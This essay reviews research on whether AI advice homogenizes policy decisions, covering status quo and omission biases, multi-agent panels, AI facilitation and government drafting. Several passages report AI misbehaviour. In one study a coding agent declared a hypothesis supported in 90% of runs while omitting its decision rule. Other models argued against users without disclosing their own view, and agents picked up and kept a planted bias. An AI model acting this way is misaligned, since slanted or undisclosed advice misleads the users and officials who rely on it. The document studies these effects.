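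*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether AI advice makes decisions more alike. In an earlier project, 73 research teams had independently analysed the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and had reached very different estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the same task to Claude Code and Codex, two AI systems that can write and run their own analyses, and ran each 20 times.

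Both systems used more than one method. Codex's methods were about as varied as those of the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models per run as Codex. The systems' estimates were mostly close to the human ones. The most common result in all three groups was no clear effect, which appeared in 59% of the human models, 61% of Codex's and 77% of Claude Code's. However, on a combined measure of support for social policy, both systems produced a different spread of estimates from the human teams. The systems seem to have built that measure more uniformly.

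The conclusions were easier to manipulate than the estimates. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the systems to act as a researcher with anti-immigration views, the methods changed but the overall findings did not. They then told the systems to look for results that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of its runs, up from 10%, although its estimates hardly changed. It mostly left out the rule it should have used to decide whether those estimates supported the hypothesis.

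Two governments that use the same AI system might reach opposite conclusions if each asks it to support its own plan. Their policies would stay different, but this wouldn't protect either government from mistakes, because the system would justify whatever each already wanted. If a company gave a slanted instruction to an assistant that many governments used, their conclusions could all shift in the same direction while their analyses still looked varied.

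This study covers a single question, and the systems could search the web, where they may have found earlier answers to it. They also analysed data rather than choosing a policy. The Copenhagen study included contested political topics, but it counted claims and did not track readers' decisions. Officials who receive the same advice still face different voters, budgets and courts, so similar advice need not lead to similar laws. The evidence does not yet show how much of the similarity survives these differences, or whether it would lead governments towards the same untested policy or the same familiar one.

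### When everyone can copy the leader

A simulation of science helps show when shared advice is useful. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) modelled 100 researchers who each made 20 yes-or-no decisions about their methods. A drug developer, for example, must decide how to predict which molecules will work, which animals to test them on and how patients will take the drug. The value of each decision depended on nine others, so a researcher could easily get stuck at a local optimum, a set of choices that no small change would improve.

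The AI in the model could advise on only ten decisions, half of a researcher's method. In each round, a researcher had a 10% chance of looking at the methods of successful neighbours. Otherwise the researcher either tried changing one decision or asked the AI, which passed on the best-performing researcher's choices for those ten decisions. Researchers adopted a change only if it improved their own results. The AI therefore extended payoff bias to the whole community, but its advice did not take into account the user's other ten decisions.

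This advice helped when the two halves of the problem were nearly separate. When at least 80% of the links between decisions were within the same half, a method that worked for the leader usually worked for others too, and communities that used AI moderately did better than those without it. When the share was 70% or less, the advice made little difference at best, and heavy use did harm. Averaged across all settings, AI reduced the variety of methods by about 25%.

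Fazelpour and colleagues give two reasons for the harm. When the advice worked, everyone quickly adopted the current leader's method and stopped looking for a better one. Researchers also wasted a round whenever they tried advice that did not fit, instead of trying something of their own.

Those with narrow expertise gained most, because the AI covered decisions they could not explore alone. Those who could explore 15 of the 20 decisions gained at first, but often finished worse off than without AI. Results from the first few rounds alone would have favored using the AI for both groups.

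Laws differ in the same way as these research problems. A country can probably adopt another's standard for electric plugs easily, but a pension system depends on local employers, families and courts, so advice to copy the most successful country is safer for plugs than for pensions. The model also leaves out delayed harm. If the leader's method had a flaw that took years to appear, the AI would recommend the method to everyone in the meantime.

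### Groups that keep their distance

If shared advice reduces variety, boundaries between groups might preserve some of it. Zhong and colleagues tested this in a model of how skills improve over generations. Each learner copies the most skilled person they can find. Most fall short, but a few lucky or inventive learners surpass the person they copied, and the next generation copies them.

Zhong and colleagues distinguish two ways of using AI. People who use it as a *complement* ask for guidance and do most of the work themselves. People who use it as a *substitute* let it do most of the work. Both ways reduce the average learning error, which the model calls α, and the spread of results, called β, but substitution reduces both more. In a group of N learners, the best one can expect to exceed the previous best by

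β(ln N + 0.58) − α

The spread matters more in a large group because more people have a chance of an exceptional result. The table applies this formula to 1,000 learners, with invented starting values of α = 5 and β = 1. As in one of Zhong and colleagues' comparisons, complementary use cuts the error by 20% and the spread by 5%, while substitution cuts both by half.

| Use of AI | Average learner, compared with the previous best | Best learner, compared with the previous best |
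|---|---|---|
| None | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Complement | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| Substitute | −2.2 | +1.2 |

Using AI as a substitute gives the average person the best immediate result but halves the rate at which the group improves. In Zhong and colleagues' simulation, the group that used AI as a complement overtook the group that used it as a substitute after 18 generations. But individuals copy whoever is currently doing better, so substitution takes over when everyone mixes freely.

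This outcome can change if people mostly copy members of their own group, because substitution then spreads slowly between groups. A group that uses AI as a complement has time to pull ahead, and others begin to copy it. In one set of 100 runs, this happened reliably only when people had more than about 90% of their contacts within their own group.

Modern societies may not be that separate, especially if the same assistant is available in all of them. In Zhong and colleagues' model, there is one general AI system and habits of using it spread only from person to person, so the model leaves out a company changing the default for every user overnight. They acknowledge that experiments have not confirmed the basic model, and that AI might speed up learning so much that people would reach a high level of skill before progress stalled. Variety is also protected in the model because a better group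 wins in the end, which would help little if the losing group's mistake had already harmed everyone.

### Would more models help?

Using several different models as a remedy has had mixed results. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, replacing the single model with five from different developers, and giving those models a range of invented personalities, made people's stories and explanations more varied in most settings. In some cases variety was highest when only part of the population used AI, because the AI-assisted work differed from what people wrote alone.

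Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, got a less encouraging result when AI agents discussed decisions. Panels of agents reviewed computer code, job applicants or scientific papers over five rounds. In the hiring panels, four agents scored each applicant, read one another's scores and reasons, then scored the applicant again. In most settings, the variance of the scores within a panel fell by at least half. The agents also became harder to persuade, and by the final round average scores changed less than a fifth as much as they had after the first.

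Early mistakes could therefore last. Ganesh and colleagues gave one hiring agent biased instructions for two rounds. The other agents picked up the bias and kept it after the instructions ended. In the coding task, discussion reduced security flaws by up to half overall, but some types became more common in the programs that reviewers approved. Models from different companies often missed the same types of flaw.

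Two possible remedies did not solve these problems. Running the same model repeatedly with different random choices changed the scores and the code a little, but did not remove the bias or the blind spots. Panels of models from different companies had the same failures.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the variety of ideas from people working separately, while Ganesh and colleagues measured errors among agents that kept reading one another's opinions. Five models can describe the disappearing stars in five ways and still overlook the same security flaw. Discussion can then remove their initial disagreement, much as people in an information cascade stop using their own evidence. Recording each agent's judgment before the discussion and keeping any early objections in view might help, though that would not reveal a flaw that all the models had missed.

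Rewording the request has similar limits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling images. With the wordings that worked best, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that they could classify. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. Collier found that models told to avoid the obvious answer tended to agree on the next most obvious one. Giving models a random number to choose with, or specific details about the person asking, did change their advice.

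Fazelpour and colleagues compared similar remedies in their simulation. In one version, the AI picked at random from the top tenth of researchers instead of always copying the leader. This preserved the benefits of AI under heavy use when the two halves of the problem were fully separate, but it did not help when they were closely linked, because a randomly chosen method was no more likely to suit the user. In another version, the AI used each researcher's whole method to suggest the single change that would improve it most. This helped in a much wider range of conditions. Researchers did better still if they spent their own time exploring the decisions the AI could not advise on.

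In the simulation, the personalized AI always had correct information about which change would help. An AI advising a real government would need detailed local knowledge, much of it unwritten, and no one could tell it the long-term results of a policy that no society had tried.

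## Does AI advice favour the untested or the familiar?

AI advice that is the same everywhere can slow or speed the spread of new policies, depending on what it recommends. Advice against a new policy makes it look worse, which raises its adoption threshold, while advice in favour lowers the threshold and, if strong enough, removes it.

AI advice could instead show *status quo bias*, which means favouring an option because it is already in place. Suppose such advice halved everyone's willingness to switch, in both directions. The threshold would stay the same, but each change would take about twice as long, including a return to the old behaviour after a mistake. Societies would also stay different from one another, since each would be advised to keep its own policies.

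### The same plan, old and new

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović looked for status quo bias in climate-related advice from 11 language models. They wrote more than 7,500 queries about cars, recipes, home heating and policy and put each to at least six of the models, making nearly 55,000 prompts, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026).

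In the controlled part of its study, ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) gave chatbots policy queries based on 24 scenarios. It varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. In one scenario, a political staffer asked whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advised against the pause, but when the staffer asked whether to repeal an existing pause with the same trade-off, it advised keeping it.

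Six chatbots endorsed a plan about 70% of the time when it was already in place and 34% of the time when it was new. So in at least 36% of the pairs, a chatbot endorsed an existing plan but not the identical new one. Being already in place roughly doubled a plan's rate of endorsement. *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) makes the effect sound larger because its figure, "7.5 times more likely" to advise staying the course, is a ratio of odds. Differences between chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation in answers, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

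Status quo bias was weak or absent in the other areas. About 40% of the recipes were vegetarian or vegan and 21% of the heating suggestions were heat pumps, and neither the recipes nor the heating advice showed clear signs of the bias. Chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to someone whose old car was electric, but the researchers call this result tentative. Someone who has owned an electric car probably also has somewhere to charge a new one. Chatbots recommended electric cars more often to Norwegians than to Canadians, but in both countries less often than people were already buying them.

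Preferring an existing policy can be sensible because, unlike a new one, it has a record of results. Both versions of the Waterloo scenarios had the same trade-off, so the bias appeared even without this reason for it. But pausing wind turbines is a modest policy with a known downside, so the experiment doesn't show how chatbots would judge a radical policy with large benefits and a small chance of ruin.

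People have the same bias. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a nationally representative sample rated a town layout that prioritised cycling and walking over driving. People who read that the layout was planned rated it lower than those who read that it already existed. This difference was larger than the effect of being a cyclist or a regular driver. An AI adviser will therefore make a government more cautious only if the AI is more biased than the officials it advises.

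A chatbot's conventional advice may be unfamiliar to the people who ask for it. EHN's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* describes an earlier study in which four chatbots answered questions about nine environmental problems. They consistently favoured small changes over radical ones, but largely ignored Indigenous and local knowledge. Such a chatbot could discourage a government from adopting a radical policy and still advise a village to give up a custom as useful as the long washing of manioc.

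### A preference for doing nothing

*Omission bias* means judging harm caused by action more harshly than equal harm caused by inaction. Doing nothing usually leaves the current policy in place, but if a change is already under way, doing nothing lets it continue. An adviser with omission bias might tell a minister not to start a dangerous programme, but also not to stop one that the previous minister had scheduled.

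Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared four language models with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, even when action would have helped more people. The difference persisted when the researchers reworded the dilemmas and when they used everyday ones from Reddit. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, although the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists GPT-4o as an exception.

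Both biases probably come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. A version of Llama 3.1 with that training showed them, while the version without it did not. If developers train their chatbots in similar ways, the chatbots may all be excessively cautious in the same way.

Later research suggests that omission bias is weaker in larger models. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer. In the first version, a friend will kill the deer to end its suffering only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. Advice to do nothing in both versions would leave the deer suffering in the first and dead in the second, so it can't reflect a consistent view about whether the deer should be killed.

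Models gave this pair of answers in 6% to 55% of the dilemmas. In three families of models, the larger model did so less often than the smaller one (30% compared with 55%, 11% with 49%, and 17% with 27%). These figures overstate how common the bias is, because Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas likely to reveal it. The eight models averaged about 30% on the chosen dilemmas and 17% on a random selection from the full set.

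The model with the least omission bias had the most action bias, recommending action in both versions 23% of the time. Asking models to state a moral principle before they answered reduced omission bias on average but increased action bias. Asking them to argue against their own first answer made omission bias worse.

Some of the newest models lean towards approval. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports 1.35 million trials on ten recent models, which kept each dilemma the same and varied only the form of the question. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the word "no". GPT-5.6 Luna tended to give the affirmative verdict whether the question asked if it approved of a course or opposed it. This tendency measured 0.42 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and more reasoning reduced it to 0.22. An official might get a different answer from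 such a model by asking "Do you oppose this plan?" instead of "Do you approve of this plan?"

Huang's test doesn't separate action from inaction, so it can't show whether omission bias has disappeared from these models. It does suggest that models give more reliable advice when they write their decisions in their own words instead of choosing between fixed answers. The decisions they wrote largely agreed with how they had rated each option on a scale.

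### Advice that pushes in one direction

Status quo bias favours different policies in different countries, but some models favour the same position whichever way the user leans. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models. They first made each model choose a side, then asked it for advice while posing as a user who leaned one way or the other.

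On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral and Qwen mostly followed the user. Grok 4.6 argued for the side it had chosen. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. All six could argue either side forcefully when asked, so the differences probably come from how developers trained them.

Across all topics, models criticized the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when that position conflicted with the side they had chosen, and in 16% when it matched. In 85% of the replies that argued against the user, the model did not disclose that it had a view. Officials in every country that used the same model could mistake such replies for neutral summaries of the evidence.

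Models that agree with the user would do less to make policies alike, but they might not weaken the unilateralist's curse. A critical adviser might talk an over-optimistic government out of a harmful action, while an agreeable one would encourage it. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) reports that models' answers on environmental questions shifted towards the user's stated ideology.

Asking for long-term advice can bring out a model's own leanings. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had models vote on behalf of 100 fictional Americans. As "delegates", the models predicted how each person would vote. As "trustees", they estimated what would be best for each person and voted for that. (Burke, the defender of tradition, also argued that a representative owes voters his own judgment.)

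On contested policies, GPT-4o's votes matched its own default position 63% of the time when it voted as a delegate, and 83% of the time when it voted as a trustee and gave most weight to the long term. Average support for more immigration across the four models rose from 59% to 92%, so in this case the models favoured change. On questions where experts largely agree, the same method moved votes towards the experts' view. For example, support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%.

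A government that fears irreversible harm has good reason to ask an AI model about a policy's long-term effects. The answer may reflect expert knowledge if there is any, but for an untried policy it may reflect little more than the model's default. Fulay and colleagues used older models and invented voters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems.

Language models also clearly favour one new technology, AI itself. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for five recommendations on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest or what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list about studying or starting a company, but in only 41% of those about investment.

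Recommending AI often isn't proof of bias, because AI may be a good choice. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore asked the models to estimate salaries for real jobs. Replacing an ordinary job title with an AI-related one, with all other details unchanged, raised the estimate by about 10%. The real salaries in the matched pairs differed by less than 3%.

These questions were about personal and business decisions, not public policy. But if models also overrate AI when advising governments, they could encourage many countries to adopt it at the same time. Acemoglu and Lensman argue for gradual adoption of technologies like this, whose dangers may take decades to appear.

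The results on AI and immigration don't contradict the Waterloo study, because an idea can be both familiar and untested. Thousands of articles discuss universal basic income, for example, but hardly any country has tried it nationwide. A model trained on those articles might readily recommend it if the question didn't mention the existing policy. The present evidence doesn't show whether the model would still recommend it if the question did mention that policy.

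### Do people act on the advice?

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people rated AI advisers far above human ones but chose to donate about the same amount after talking to either. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some did not discuss it.

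| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 |
| Another participant | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

The differences were small enough to be due to chance, but they don't rule out a real effect. Compared with no advice, the results are consistent with anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1.

The advice itself may explain why donations changed so little. Human advisers who suggested an amount suggested £35.90 on average, and ChatGPT suggested £36.70. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But in conversation it adapted to the user, and it affirmed the user's plans in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. The experiment therefore tested an agreeable adviser and doesn't show how people respond to one that pushes them towards a particular choice.

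Other studies have found that advice can change what people do or think. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether a human or an AI had written it. Pradhan and colleagues cite research in which AI advice changed people's judgments even when they knew its source. They also cite research in which ordinary conversations with AI had no detectable effect.

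Officials differ from these participants in ways that could make AI advice more or less influential. Most people know roughly how much they want to give to charity, and participants' first choices strongly predicted their final ones. A minister deciding on an unfamiliar technology may have no such starting point, and people tend to copy others more when they are unsure. Officials may also ask AI to draft a list of options, and then might never consider the ones it leaves out. But they also have colleagues, lawyers and opponents who can object to bad advice.

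There is little direct evidence on how politicians use AI. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models 15 proposals for Romanian laws and asked them to explain the reasons for each. The models did well on standard bills, such as those that put European Union directives into national law. For politically unusual proposals, they invented plausible reasons that did not match the official ones. AI advice may therefore be least reliable on new kinds of policy, where officials have the least experience to check it against.

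Even a weak influence can matter if it pushes everyone the same way. Suppose ten parliaments each have 101 members, who vote independently and are equally likely to vote for or against a new policy. Each parliament rejects the policy half the time, so all ten reject it about once in 1,000 cases. If AI advice raises each member's chance of voting against it from 50% to 55%, each parliament rejects it 84% of the time and all ten do so 18% of the time. Equally strong advice in favour would give the same 18% chance that all ten adopt it. An experiment with 150 people in each group, like the one on donations, would usually fail to detect a shift of five percentage points.

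### When the familiar is dangerous

An adviser with status quo bias resists a new policy only until a government adopts it. After that, the bias protects the policy, even if it was a mistake. In a simplified version of the Waterloo result, suppose an adviser endorses a new policy if its drawbacks cancel less than 34% of its benefits, but favours keeping an existing policy unless its drawbacks cancel more than 70%. Several governments adopt a policy whose drawbacks seem to cancel 20% of its benefits. Twenty years later, they learn that the true figure is 60%. The adviser would reject a new policy with that figure, but it tells all of them to keep the one they have.

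A shared preference for the familiar could also mean that nobody tries alternatives when conditions change, which is how the simulated populations of copiers died out. If each of ten governments has a 10% chance of trying a new response to a crisis, there is a 65% chance that at least one will run an experiment that the others can learn from. If AI advice halves each government's chance, the figure falls to 40%. Advice that seems slightly too cautious for any single government could therefore prevent an experiment that would have been useful to all of them.

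Wynes thinks favouring the status quo may be good for matters such as proven medical advice but harmful for climate policy, where carrying on as before does damage. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* similarly suggests judging each bias by how well it works in practice. That is reasonable for decisions people make often, but it can't measure how well a bias protects against a disaster that would happen only once.

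Wynes advises users to ask a chatbot to make the case for doing something new. This would help correct excessive caution about a cheap trial that a government could stop at any time, but it might remove a useful restraint on a policy that nobody could reverse. A government would therefore want its adviser to be more cautious about irreversible changes than about merely new ones. None of these experiments compared the two, so they don't show whether current models make that distinction.

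## AI tools that make agreement and adoption faster

A government that takes an AI system's advice must still persuade its legislature, bargain with the people who would lose from the new policy, and make sure that everyone keeps to the deal. This can take years, which gives other countries time to see how the first adopters fare. *Coordination technology* means tools that make it easier for a group to reach or enforce agreements. If AI makes such tools cheap, societies could adopt untested policies much faster, but they could also agree more easily to wait.

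Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a series by a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes four such tools. In *fast facilitation*, an AI system would interview each member of a group privately, identify where they agree and disagree, and revise a proposal until most members can accept it. In *automated negotiation*, each party would have an AI delegate that learns the party's wishes. The delegates would bargain through a neutral system that can receive confidential information without disclosing it, and bring back a deal within minutes. *Cheap arbitration* would settle disputes cheaply enough that people would sign contracts they now avoid for fear of a court case. In *confidential monitoring*, an AI auditor would inspect an organization's private records, answer only the questions both sides had agreed on, and then delete the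 records.

Simple AI facilitation tools already work. High-stakes negotiation and arbitration would need security and provable neutrality that nobody has yet achieved, and a treaty-monitoring system would also have to withstand governments trying to fool it. So tools that speed up agreement will probably arrive before tools that can check whether everyone is keeping a promise to hold back.

### The Habermas Machine

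Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known early test of AI facilitation, which involved 5,734 people in Britain, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people debating under ideal conditions will come to agree.

Each member of a small group, usually five people, wrote a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible statements for the group, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used those predictions to run a simulated election. Members then ranked the leading statements and criticized the winner, and the system wrote new versions in response. The whole round took about 15 minutes.

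In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and could earn a generous bonus for writing statements the others liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced one. The machine's main advantage was speed, since it wrote a statement in seconds and people needed several minutes.

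Opinions also moved closer together. In one experiment, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read one another's opinions did not converge. Mediated groups seemed to converge even in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that mediation matters more than who provides it.

A mediator can treat dissenters fairly and still reduce their number. The revised statements gave minority opinions slightly more weight than their share of members (36% versus 29%). Even so, the majority grew in about 30% of the rounds that began with disagreement, while the minority grew in 20 to 26%.

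The last experiment is the most relevant to separation between societies. Tessler and colleagues recruited 200 people representative of the British population and had every group discuss the same nine questions. Groups that never met tended to move in the same direction on five of them. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit didn't move. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts, so the groups may have found the same arguments persuasive. But the machine doesn't check facts and participants heard no expert testimony, so many groups could agree with one another and all be misinformed.

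### Does easier agreement mean better decisions?

Unlike the Habermas Machine's questions, the hiring task in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) had a correct answer. Each member of the 138 three-person groups knew some facts about the candidates that the others didn't, and a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling these facts. In some groups, an AI facilitator that didn't know the answer summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and argued against an early favourite. With the AI, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without it.

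Some of that gain may have come from agreement alone, because a group succeeded only if all three members voted the same way. But when the AI addressed the whole group, members also shared more of their private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7. People in an information cascade go wrong because such facts stay private, so this kind of facilitator could make a group's agreement better evidence that its choice is right. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) similarly found that an AI facilitator drew out more information without lengthening the discussion, though groups still had trouble using what they heard.

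Other experiments are less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide real money among charities. AI facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, but it changed some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having the facilitator, and they reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitator was influencing the result. A tool can also influence a group before it meets. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that language models add a slant when they edit people's messages about contested topics, and shows mathematically how a social network can amplify that slant.

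AI agents that join a group as members can make agreement harder. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked groups of people and AI agents to agree on a description of an abstract shape over 40 rounds. When one member in eight was an agent, consensus was 8% stronger than in all-human groups. When a third were agents, it was 23% weaker, because neither side fully adapted to the other. Consensus recovered when three quarters were agents, but the people in those groups adopted the agents' language of triangles and squares, whereas human-led groups compared the shape to things like a sitting rabbit.

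There is fair evidence that AI can help small groups agree in some settings, and weaker evidence that they then agree on better answers. These studies measured opinions and choices at the end of a short session, and the results did not bind any of the participants.

### From agreement to adoption

AI tools that make agreement easier could weaken a society's protection against irreversible mistakes by carrying a new practice past its adoption threshold in one jump. Above that threshold, the practice keeps spreading. Conformity holds it back while its supporters are scattered, since each of them would have to switch alone. A negotiation tool could collect conditional promises, in which people agree to switch only if enough others do. Suppose the threshold is one third, 10% of people have already switched, and another 35% would switch if enough others did. Without the tool, the 10% would dwindle,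 but with it the share could reach 45% in a day and then keep growing.

People can already make such agreements without AI. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, US states promise to give their presidential electors to whoever wins the most votes nationwide, but only once states with a majority of the electors have joined. They would then all switch at the same election, and none would have tried the new system first. The idea that AI tools will make such agreements common is conjecture.

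Easier agreement could also shorten the time between the first adopter and the last. Suppose ten countries adopt a policy in turn, and its harm appears 20 years after the first adoption. Each later country needs three years to reach agreement after its neighbour has adopted the policy, one year to draft a law and one year to put it into effect. Four countries will have adopted the policy before the harm appears. If AI cuts drafting to a month, the number rises only to five. If AI also cuts the time to reach agreement to six months, all ten will have adopted the policy by year 15.

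Agreement is therefore the step to watch, and people's limited attention has so far restricted its speed. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants in AI-mediated discussions must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. These would largely remove that limit, but they would also remove some of the occasions for people to change their minds.

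The third danger is losing holdouts. Suppose a new farming policy would gain a country £100 million, and one reluctant region expects to lose £10 million. An automated negotiator finds that the region would agree for £20 million, which leaves both sides expecting to gain. But the country has lost the only region that could have shown what happens without the policy. Neither side had a reason to count the value of that comparison, because it would mostly have benefited other people. This too is conjecture, though the rise in unanimous groups under the Habermas Machine is a small change toward fewer holdouts. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a related objection by Volpe, who argues that designing a system to maximize consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation.

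### Governments that draft with AI

The best-documented government uses of AI for policy are American, and most speed up drafting. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write safety rules with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel told colleagues, "We want good enough," according to notes of the meeting. According to Undark (2026), staff members said the tool could produce a proposed rule in minutes or seconds, while writing one usually takes months or years. Officials apparently expected AI to do 80% to 90% of the work (Ascher, 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*).

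A tool called SweetREX helps officials decide which regulations to delete. Its criteria covered rules that imposed costs on private companies, limited business innovation or used race-based classifications, according to the left-wing magazine Jacobin, whose article *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) is based on released government documents. The housing department's reviewer guide, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), told staff to go through a spreadsheet with one row for each section of a regulation and enter any changes.

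Officials had evidently decided to cut regulation before they used SweetREX, so AI didn't choose the direction of policy, but it may have strongly influenced which rules they cut. The best evidence of that influence would be a count of how often reviewers overruled the tool, since a reviewer with hundreds of rows to check may accept most of its suggestions.

Faster drafting hasn't always led to faster legal change. The Department of Government Efficiency proposed using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026 and promised to save 93% of the labour. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, reported that the expected surge in proposals had not happened. In the House of Representatives, staff members and outside groups now draft bills with Claude and ChatGPT. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, relays a report that the lawyers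 who check bills take longer to repair these drafts than to write new ones. Their office had 78 attorneys early in the current Congress. In a previous Congress, it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many as members introduced.

AI is also used at a later stage of rulemaking. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to analyse public comments, and that former officials warn courts may overturn the resulting rules. For now, these checks preserve much of the old delay.

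There is less evidence of AI choosing a policy. In 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked chatbots for a second opinion, including what others had done and whether he should think the opposite. That year the United Arab Emirates announced plans to have AI suggest changes to its laws, which it expected to speed up lawmaking by 70%. In April 2025 people noticed that several chatbots, when asked for an easy way to set tariffs, suggested a formula much like the one the US government had just used. Nobody has shown that officials got it from a chatbot.

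### Is delay a safeguard?

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that slowness has protected humanity. By their account, people have never agreed on what is good for them, and societies have lived with contradictory goals and policies because information moved slowly and institutions were cumbersome. The damage from bad decisions was usually local, gradual and partly reversible. Artificial general intelligence would speed up decisions and tie economies and governments more closely together, so contradictions that once took decades to cause trouble could do so everywhere at once.

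Their evidence consists of cases in which fast or tightly connected systems failed. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, automated trading drove American share prices down about 9% and most of the way back up within an hour. The other cases are the financial crisis of 2007–08, supply chain failures during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

Of these cases, only the Flash Crash and the false alarm clearly show the value of a pause. In the Flash Crash, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. The supply chains failed mainly because companies kept too little in reserve, and slower decisions would not have given them more stock. The financial crisis built up over years, so regulators already had plenty of time to act.

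A similar pause made matters worse in China. In January 2016 its stock exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Investors apparently rushed to sell before the halts could trap them. The rule closed the market twice in four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading. Regulators then suspended the rule.

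Delay can also cause deaths without preventing any mistake. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes how the United States reformed its system for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates took part in many rounds of consultation, and the new system won wide praise, but the process took 20 years. People who would have received a kidney under the better rules went without one in the meantime.

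The argument therefore shows only that some delays help. Sornette and colleagues accept this limit when they recommend keeping friction "where friction is functional", but they don't test the mandatory delays and deployment limits they propose, or explain how to recognize a useful delay beforehand. A delay is most likely to help when people will learn something during it, when it interrupts a chain reaction, or when it lets someone reconsider an irreversible act. Leaders can also remove friction without new technology, as Mao did in 1958 by punishing cautious officials.

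### Agreements to wait or to turn back

The same tools could also strengthen the protections they threaten. When no society wants to be the first to try a policy, automated negotiation could arrange for the others to pay one to do it. In the earlier example of ten societies, the first would expect to lose one unit by going first, while the other nine together would expect to gain about 73. If each of the nine paid half a unit in advance, the first would come out 3.5 units ahead on average, and the rest would have good reason to wait for its results.

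Societies could also pool those results. Suppose 5,000 people in each of ten countries try a drug that seriously injures one person in 10,000. It would take about two injuries to make a doctor suspicious, and a single country has only a 9% chance of seeing two or more. If all ten countries share their records, the chance is 96%. Privacy laws and commercial secrecy often prevent such sharing, but a trusted AI auditor could search the combined records for a pattern without showing anybody's file to another country.

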